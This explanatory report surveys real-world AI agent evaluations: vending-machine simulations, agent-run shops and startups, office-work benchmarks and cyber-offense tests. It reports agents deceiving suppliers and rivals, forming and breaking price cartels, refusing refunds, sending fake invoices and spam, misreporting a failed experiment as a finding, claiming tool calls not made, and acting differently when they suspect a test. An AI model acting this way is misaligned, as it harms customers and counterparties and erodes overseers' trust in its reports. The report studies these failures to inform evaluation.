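In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead concluded that the system had failed and announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it e-mailed the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It answered further prompts by repeating that the business was dead. o3-mini's worst run started with the same mistake. The model later wrote that it was moving on to the next day without making the tool call to do so, and it continued like this for about 1,300 messages.

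The scores show little of this. Claude's worst result, $476, is the starting money minus 12 daily fees, and it is higher than GPT-4o's average. Someone who saw only that number might think the agent had been too cautious.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that the models failed because their memory was full. Claude stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. These results are good evidence against the idea that a growing prompt confuses the model, but they don't rule out forgetting. An agent with a full memory loses its oldest text with every new message, so it may lose a fact it needs weeks after the memory fills.

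### The current version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 million to 100 million tokens. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

The score is now only the money in the bank, and the agent is told this in its prompt. Earlier scores also counted unsold stock, which made the results look better. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini had ended with more than $500 in cash, and in its highest-scoring run Claude kept ordering new products instead of using what was in the storeroom.

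In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average of $15,515. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices. The ranking of the leading models therefore seems to depend more on how well they bargain than on whether they collapse, as models did in 2025. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's average, although this figure was calculated rather than achieved by a person.

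A model can also score lower if it recognizes the test. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the model recalled details of the 2025 paper, including the formula for customers. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was part of the test. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Fable 5.2 might run a real machine more boldly, so its low rank is weak evidence that it is bad at business.

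### Profit from lies and price-fixing

A bank balance doesn't show how an agent made its money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) looks at what the agents wrote to suppliers, customers and rivals. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

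The balances below come from runs in which each agent had no competitors. The evidence of price-fixing comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location and can e-mail each other.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
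| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids; proposed or joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected price cartels |

Some of the lies got the agents lower prices. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to charge $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a second supplier that the first one charged $1.00, and the second matched that price. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them and got a 40% price cut, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models.

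But the highest scorer did not lie, so an agent doesn't need to deceive anyone to do well. However, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was more honest than earlier versions but made much less money than Opus 4.7. The models differ in many other ways, so neither comparison shows how much money the lies made. A better experiment would run the same model with and without a rule against lying. Andon Labs also described Opus 4.8 as "scared of getting caught", so it might behave differently if it thought nobody was watching.

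In the arena, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 also made less money than Opus 5 when each ran a machine with no competitors, so its refusal to collude can't explain that difference.

The agents often broke their agreements with each other. In a game that TechCrunch reported and Reece (2026) summarized, three agents were buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in these tests, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3, it said nothing about doing so for a week.

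Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings may be correct, since Anthropic's audit and a year of competition for profit tested the model in different situations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the simulation doesn't prove the model would act this way in a live business. A model might treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is allowed. Petersson replies that nobody has shown that models reliably tell a benchmark from real work.

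### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs had already tried a real shop in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The prompt told Claudius that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its tools included web search, notes, control over prices and a way to talk to customers on Slack, the office chat system (Willison, *Project Vend*).

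Claudius lost money, largely because it gave in to its customers. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes over Slack. One of them pointed out that nearly all of its customers worked for Anthropic and so qualified for the employee discount. Claudius then announced a plan to end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Employees also persuaded it to stock tungsten cubes, which it sold at a substantial loss. According to Particle.news, it made up an account on Venmo, a US payment app.

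On April 1, Claudius claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who could deliver products by hand, and it sent Anthropic's security staff many alarmed messages. An agent that gives one customer a discount may simply be polite, and Claudius's announcement that it would end discount codes was sensible. The problem with its discounts became visible only in what it did over the days after that announcement and in the store's falling value.

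For the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. AllMind's *Project Vend* lists other changes, including a customer database, a better view of the stock, and two more agents, one acting as chief executive and the other making merchandise. The business also expanded to three locations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it became profitable but could still be manipulated and made legal errors. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the organization together, so we can't tell from the profit which change helped.

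A shop's results also depend on its customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that reporters at The Wall Street Journal talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. Anthropic's employees also enjoyed testing Claudius, so its losses may be larger than ordinary shoppers would cause. But some customers of a shop open to the public will try the same tricks.

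### A store and a café with human staff

In 2026, Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run. Luna, an agent running on Claude models, manages Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, and started with $100,000, according to *World's first AI store manager*. A reporter from the news site SFGATE who visited in September found no customers and a business losing money fast. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reports losses, but adds that the employees were satisfied. Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Distill Intelligence, a service that tracks company news, put the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $5,000) in one count, before costs such as rent, wages and ingredients.

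Luna's best-known decision was to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a lateness policy but forgotten it, and someone had to remind it. Luna would probably have passed a test that only asked it to write such a policy. The lapse appeared only because it had to apply the policy week after week.

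Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna recommended dismissing a worker and that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, although headlines said an AI had fired the person. Staff also helped with the earlier vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that agents made all the business decisions but could ask the company's employees to place orders and restock the machines for a fee.

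Charging for this help makes the accounts more realistic, since a human owner would also have to pay for labor. But the fee doesn't reflect the full value of being reminded of things or having someone who would stop an unlawful dismissal. These shops are good evidence that an agent can handle buying, pricing and staff with people around it, but much weaker evidence that it could do so alone. A single store's results also don't show whether a loss came from the agent's mistakes, a bad location or a poor choice of products, and a human manager might have lost money there too.

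### Businesses without staff

Some later experiments removed most of the human help. In July 2026, the research company Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours to make the business grow. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the app went from 61 users to 66 with no new revenue. The published loss was $447, but the money in the agent's accounts fell by only $99.50. The rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

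The company then gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' e-mail addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Another agent, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Together the agents spent about $360 on purchases and other transactions and $2,800 on model fees. The $360 doesn't measure the harm, and if the strangers had paid the invoices, the most harmful agent would have looked like the most successful.

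Newer simulations are designed to measure more than the final balance. *AutoVend* (2026) describes tests that trace gains and losses to individual actions or score different parts of the business separately. Its own simulation has agents run vending machines at several sites and tracks how their performance changes over time.

The most recent accounts come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the agents had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and e-mail but no human help. The rules prohibited unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, which ruled out some of the conduct Bottleneck Labs had seen. All 15 businesses lost money.

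| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

The contrast with the simulation is partly because Vending-Bench supplies the customers. Its agent has a machine on a street where people already buy drinks, while these agents had to think of a product and find someone who wanted it. They also had only three days, and a new business often pays for advertising well before it makes any sales.

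The ranking is weak evidence of which model is best at business. One venture, Same Day Funeral Programs, lost $503, which raised Fable 5.2's average loss from $128 to $203. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, including only $65 per business on advertising. All three models lost money on average, so a model that launched nothing and spent nothing would have ranked above them.

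## Agents given real office work and held to an employer's standard

An agent's work is easier to judge on office tasks than in running a new business, which can lose money because nobody wants its product, however well the agent works. With an office task, an employer has already decided that the work is worth doing, has seen employees do it, and can tell whether to use the result or send it back.

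### Epoch AI's own tasks

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, tried to hand its own work to agents. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

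Epoch scored the results against a rubric of the points on which it would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. If an employee had handed in the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes on every task.

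Some points on a rubric are much easier to earn than others, so a score of 65% doesn't mean the agents did 65% of the job. For example, the agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment testing other models. It set their token budget, which limits how much text a model can generate, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have looked into them, raised the limit and run the experiment again.

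Many automatic checks would miss this mistake because the experiment ran and the count of missing answers could be accurate. The error was in the explanation, and a reader could find it only by asking why the answers were missing. A manager who trusted the finding might have planned the larger study around it.

Epoch found a similar weakness in a separate test of AI research. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

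In the office trial, the leading agents did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to work out a standard from examples. Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphics but made a chart cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined work.

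In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a follow-up with those two models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch's result is a reason to test that claim before relying on it, although an agent's spreadsheet might meet a general industry standard and still not be what a particular employer needs.

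The October trial was small, took all its tasks from one organization, and allowed only one attempt per task, so it couldn't measure consistency. The agents failed every task, partly because of which tasks Epoch kept. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it well enough.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a wider range of work. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds from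 photographs taken at different angles.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. Epoch's rubric scores may be too generous for the same reason.

When the researchers published the test in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper ones. Across all the agents, reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

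The reviewers agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they rejected nearly everything. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers separately checked all the work that reviewers had accepted. This protects against undeserved passes but not mistaken rejections.

Scores have since risen sharply. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper on professional work published in October, still gives the old figure of 2.5% as the best result. An earlier count put Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240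 projects.

Part of the rise came from better working conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and computers that lacked much of the relevant software. Agents now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent also reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the reviewer is satisfied or the money runs out. The models have improved too, since Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% with a longer time limit and more software.

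Spending limits also affect the ranking of the newest models. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other models up to $50. The Center gave Fable 5 more because its tokens cost more, so the larger budget didn't buy three times as much work.

### A picture of a room that the agent had not modeled

One client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a malformed shape with no surface detail. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work and discovered the problem when a builder needed the measurements.

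This case helps explain why the Center still pays people to review the work. It built an automated judge, an agent that opens the work and inspects it as a client would, and adjusted it until its acceptance rate for older models matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the 6.3% that people accepted. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, while people accepted 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can be used to compare models but not to measure how much of their work is ready to use.

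The Center's explanation is that judging a 3D project requires skill with 3D software, which the judging agents lack as much as the agents doing the work do. If so, automated judges will be most misleading on the jobs where agents are weakest. The working agent's built-in reviewer presumably has the same limitation.

### Why GDPval's scores are higher

On GDPval, a test by OpenAI, agents had nearly caught up with professionals by late 2025. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. One task, for an account manager at a medical equipment maker, is to prepare a customer's price quote from a spreadsheet of prices. Experts compare an agent's finished file with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and either choose the better one or call it a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%.

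Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and with APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly design, video and other media |
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts and made harder for models | Real freelance projects |
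| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts | A model with a rubric | Trained reviewers and experts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The kind of work seems to matter more than task length in explaining these differences. Models handle text better than images, video and 3D shapes, and GDPval consists mainly of text and office files. Length can't be the whole explanation, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models score far lower on it than on GDPval. Success falls as tasks get longer in METR's software tests, but not on the Remote Labor Index.

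GDPval also gives the agent only the relevant files. Together with the prompt, they contain everything the agent needs, apart from what it can find on the web. In APEX-Agents, the relevant documents are mixed with files from unrelated projects, as they might be on an office computer. The Remote Labor Index supplies only the relevant files too, but Brand and Burnham consider this more realistic for a freelancer than for an employee.

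The judges also answer different questions. A score of 74% on GDPval means experts thought the agent's file was at least as good as the professional's in 74% of comparisons. The score doesn't show how many files were ready to use, since an expert may be choosing between two flawed files or two good ones. Reviewers for the Remote Labor Index judge whether a client would accept the work, which is closer to the decision an employer makes.

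GDPval grades finished work, and people who treat its scores as estimates of automation will overstate what agents can do. *MiniCorp* (2026) points out that each of its cases is a single piece of work judged in isolation, with no lasting company around it. The test starts after someone has defined the task and stops before anyone uses the result. An account manager may also have to find out what the customer really needs, ask the factory when it can deliver, and respond when the customer objects to the price.

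The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's trial also grade finished work, so grading a product doesn't always produce a high score. Their standard is stricter because they assess whether somebody would accept the work. But neither measures what happens after that, such as whether an accepted advertisement brought in customers.

GDPval has smaller flaws that could raise or lower scores. About 5% of its tasks, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, are set at a time that has since passed, so an agent with web access may now be able to look up what happened. OpenAI also tested Claude models through the ordinary Claude website, and they might have done better in a harness made for long tasks.

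### Workdays with colleagues and interruptions

Several newer tests include more of the surrounding job. ORGWorld (2026) simulates workdays in an organization whose people follow scripts, according to *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar test. Scripts let every agent receive the same news at the same time, which makes results easier to compare. But a scripted colleague may have no useful answer to a question the test's designers didn't expect.

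A language model can play a more flexible colleague, but it may also reveal the wrong fact or agree to something it shouldn't, as the simulated customers in τ²-bench sometimes did. *CoworkerBench* compares ways to prevent this. A designer can put limits in the colleague's prompt or build them into the software, for example by controlling what the colleague can see and when it can act. Another benchmark, TeachArena, checks each simulated reply and regenerates any that fail. These controls keep the simulated people consistent, but real colleagues may still behave differently.

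*ClawMark* spreads an agent's work over several simulated days. The best model earned a weighted score of 75.8, but no model fully completed more than 20.0% of the tasks. Agents did worse after the first change they hadn't caused. Such changes are common in an office, where a meeting may move or a customer may correct an order while the agent is working on it.

Small shortcomings can produce this large gap because they add up across a task's requirements, as errors do across its steps. An agent that meets each of six independent requirements 76% of the time will meet all six only about 19% of the time.

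*Agents' Last Exam* covers a much wider range of professions. More than 250 industry experts helped design its tasks, over 1,000 of them in 55 fields, all with outcomes that testers can verify. When the test appeared in June 2026, agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest group of tasks on average. This average includes weaker combinations of model and harness and leaves out the easier tasks, so it isn't an estimate of how much professional work agents can do. It does show that agents still had plenty of room to improve on the test.

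*Agents' Last Exam* draws its professions from the US government's classification of occupations, and GDPval starts from each sector's share of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider both approaches a mistake because AI's effects are unevenly distributed and many tasks don't justify the price of a leading model. Their own test has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and finance. That is a sensible way to track the most expensive models where customers are likely to use them, but a broad sample is better for estimating how much office work agents can take over.

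### Code that passes its tests but not a review

METR found in 2026 that maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a shared project, would reject many code patches that pass automatic tests. Passing tests therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable work even in software, which seems like the easiest professional work to check because a program can run the code and compare the results.

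A patch can fix a fault and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or break something the tests don't cover. Maintainers have to deal with those problems, so a pass rate overstates the share of patches that a project can use, even if every test correctly checks the behavior it covers.

Some coding tests now include these wider standards. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, requires agents to solve difficult problems while following the standards of a working codebase. According to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part in June 2026, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5.

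### What unfinished work is worth

The agents' work in Epoch's trial could still help an employee willing to check it and fix the mistakes, and Hong and colleagues don't conclude that the agents were useless. A designer, for instance, might redraw Fable 5.1's cluttered chart from the same data.

They also argue that an employer's standard can make progress look like failure. An agent that improves from meeting 65% of the rubric to meeting 95% would still fail if the last 5% mattered, but a small further gain could then let it take over the task. Epoch has already seen this with the basic charts it removed from the trial. Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work.

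*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that agents improve steadily beneath such thresholds. The study draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. An employer could still experience a jump, because the decision to hand over a task is usually all or nothing. The study covers only text tasks suited to language models, so it doesn't show that 3D design will follow the same pattern.

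Mazeika and colleagues found that agents improved steadily even when nearly every project failed. They asked reviewers which of two agents' deliverables was closer to acceptable, and reviewers generally chose the newer model's. A test that recorded only whether the work was accepted would have missed most of this improvement.

An agent that usually fails can also be worth trying. Suppose a person needs H hours for a project, the agent produces acceptable work with probability p, and checking that work takes r hours. If the person starts again whenever the agent fails, trying the agent first saves time on average when

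r < p × H

For Fable 5's acceptance rate of 15.8% and a project of 11.5 hours, the limit on review time is about 1.8 hours. Reviewers in the original Remote Labor Index study took an average of 11 minutes. They had a professional's finished version for comparison, which a real client wouldn't have, but a client could take several times as long to review the work and still save time.

The agent also has to cost less than the freelance fees it saves. At the average price of $633, an agent with a 15.8% chance of success would save about $100 per attempt on average, which is less than it would cost if it spent its whole $150 budget. Opus 4.8 would save about $53 per attempt on average, just enough to cover a full $50 budget. These figures assume that the accepted projects have average prices, but Manus's early successes were cheaper than average.

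An agent can benefit workers without replacing them. *JobBench* (2026) has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, chosen with the help of a survey in which over 1,500 workers said what they would like AI to do for them. It is meant to encourage developers to build agents for the work people want to hand over, not only the work with the most economic value. By this standard, an agent that prepares a tedious first draft may succeed even if its user has to finish the job.

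But partial work saves time only if its mistakes are easy to find. A client can reject an 8-second video almost immediately, while finding the fault in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment might require going through the runs. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend a larger share of their time checking results as agents do more of the work.

Checking may also get harder as agents improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still found important gaps, but they were harder to describe than the simple errors and invented facts of earlier models. An employee who could catch an older model's made-up figure may lack the expertise to notice a newer model's poor judgment.

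## Security work: exam questions compared with agents that find real flaws

Security work is easier to check than a chart or a research plan because an attack on a test computer either works or fails. In office work, high scores for finished files overstated what agents could take over. Ordinary security tests may instead understate what agents can do, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues. The error may be largest for output-based measures, since a model that only answers questions about hacking never uses a computer.

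### From exam questions to software in use

The simplest security tests are exams, in which a tester asks a model hundreds of questions and scores the answers automatically. AISI wrote about this common technique in 2024. One question might ask which of four settings leaves a server exposed. A model can answer correctly and still be unable to find the faulty setting on a real server.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, an agent breaks into a small, self-contained system to retrieve hidden text, the flag. A practice network, or cyber range, links many such steps. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company's computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Flaws found in software that people use are the hardest to score, because there is no answer key and somebody has to confirm each one. The benchmark CyberGym avoids this problem by asking agents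 to reproduce known flaws. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on it.

Agents improved quickly on the puzzles and then on the networks. In *Cybench* (2024), a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, the researchers' agents solved nothing that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete the network test The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts.

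A model with a modest score on a practice network can still produce useful results on real software. GPT-5.5 completed the practice network The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. In June 2026, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used models including GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, to search for bugs in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week. In July, AISI described using several leading models to test a copy of its own research platform, and each found weaknesses worth fixing.

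These comparisons favor the work on real software, because any bug counts in a search, while an agent completes a network only if it gets through the whole chain of steps. Dozens of engineers also worked on the Trail of Bits project, but the agents in AISI's networks worked alone.

### Tools and harness

An agent with tools can run a program, see what happens and change its approach, which a model answering an exam question can't do. Testers now assume that agents will have tools. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gave every agent the usual programs from Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and instructions for using them, so the test can't measure how much the tools helped.

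*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by AISI researchers (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), offers indirect evidence from other fields. The researchers gave models far more tokens than usual on seven benchmarks. Scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, where the agents could run code, and by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test without tools. But they also rose by 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions answered without tools, so models can benefit from extra tokens even when they have no tools.

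The evidence that a better harness helps is older. In late 2024, US and UK government testers ran the *Cybench* puzzles with a different harness and a limit of 100 steps. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.5% on average, including a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes. That is almost seven times as long as the fastest team had needed for the hardest puzzle solved by the original researchers' agents. But the original researchers made only one attempt per puzzle and warn that the conditions differed too much for a direct comparison, so the harness may explain only part of the improvement.

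*Cybench* concluded that puzzles taking human experts several hours were beyond the models' reasoning ability, whatever the harness. This was a fair reading of the results in 2024. By May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's puzzles that were estimated to take humans eight hours or more, on every attempt.

### Larger token budgets

A token limit can stop an agent that is still making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, describes tests with compaction and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an ordinary company or criminal could afford the larger budget.

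The effect on time horizons is larger. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon on security puzzles from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI's longest puzzle takes a person about 12 hours. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which is within the range of the puzzles.

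A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could get through the network.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress over the years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without it, the newest models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. The limit makes models comparable but understates what each can do. It may also understate the rate of progress, since the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

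Larger token budgets don't help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and gained 0.3 points. On security tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the last.

### One success or every success

Someone searching for flaws can run an agent many times and needs only one success, so pass@k is the relevant measure. An employer who wants an agent to keep a network running needs it to succeed every time, which pass^k measures. The table gives estimates of both for three attempts, based on results AISI published in May 2026. Those results include a newer version of Mythos Preview and a second practice network, Cooling Tower.

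| Model and network | Successes in 10 attempts | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 | 97% | 17% |
| Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 | 71% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 | 71% | 1% |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But the exact rate doesn't affect the contrast between the columns, which is that the same agent can be a serious threat as an intruder and useless as an unsupervised employee.

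Some security researchers already report whether an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, which is what matters to an intruder. *AgentCyberRange* uses pass@3, and *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) uses pass@k to study how much an attacker could get out of one small open-weight model. *AgentCyberRange* limits each attempt to two hours and 150 or 500 steps, so its scores may miss flaws that take a long time to find.

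Whether retries work better than one long run depends on why the short runs fail. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every short attempt had an independent 5% chance, 25 of them would use the same 50 million tokens and succeed at least once 72% of the time, so retrying would be much better. But if the 5% came from a few easy tasks that the agent solves every time, retries would add nothing. On The Last Ones, ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would have produced no completions, while one attempt of 100 million had a fair chance of finishing.

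McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on tests made up of separate questions and least on tasks where the agent works in a lasting environment, such as a programming project. Most security work is like the latter. Retrying is also easy only on a private copy of the software. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

### Knowing when an attempt has succeeded

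A hundred attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one worked. To measure how much a checker helps, McFadyen and colleagues ran each test in two ways. In one, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with the checker and 8.3 without it.

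The study probably understates the checker's practical value. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and the researchers counted a task as solved if any of them was right, even when the model had no feedback. A user without a checker wouldn't know which answer to keep. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

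Many security tasks have a clear test of success, such as whether a flag is correct or an attack works on a test machine. AISI thinks this is why extra tokens seem to help most in security, programming and mathematics. In real software, the test is only partial. A crash proves that a program has a bug, but it takes more work to establish whether an attacker could use it.

Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small token budgets because short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. This measure is more useful than an average score to someone planning a search, because even an agent with a low success rate can be affordable.

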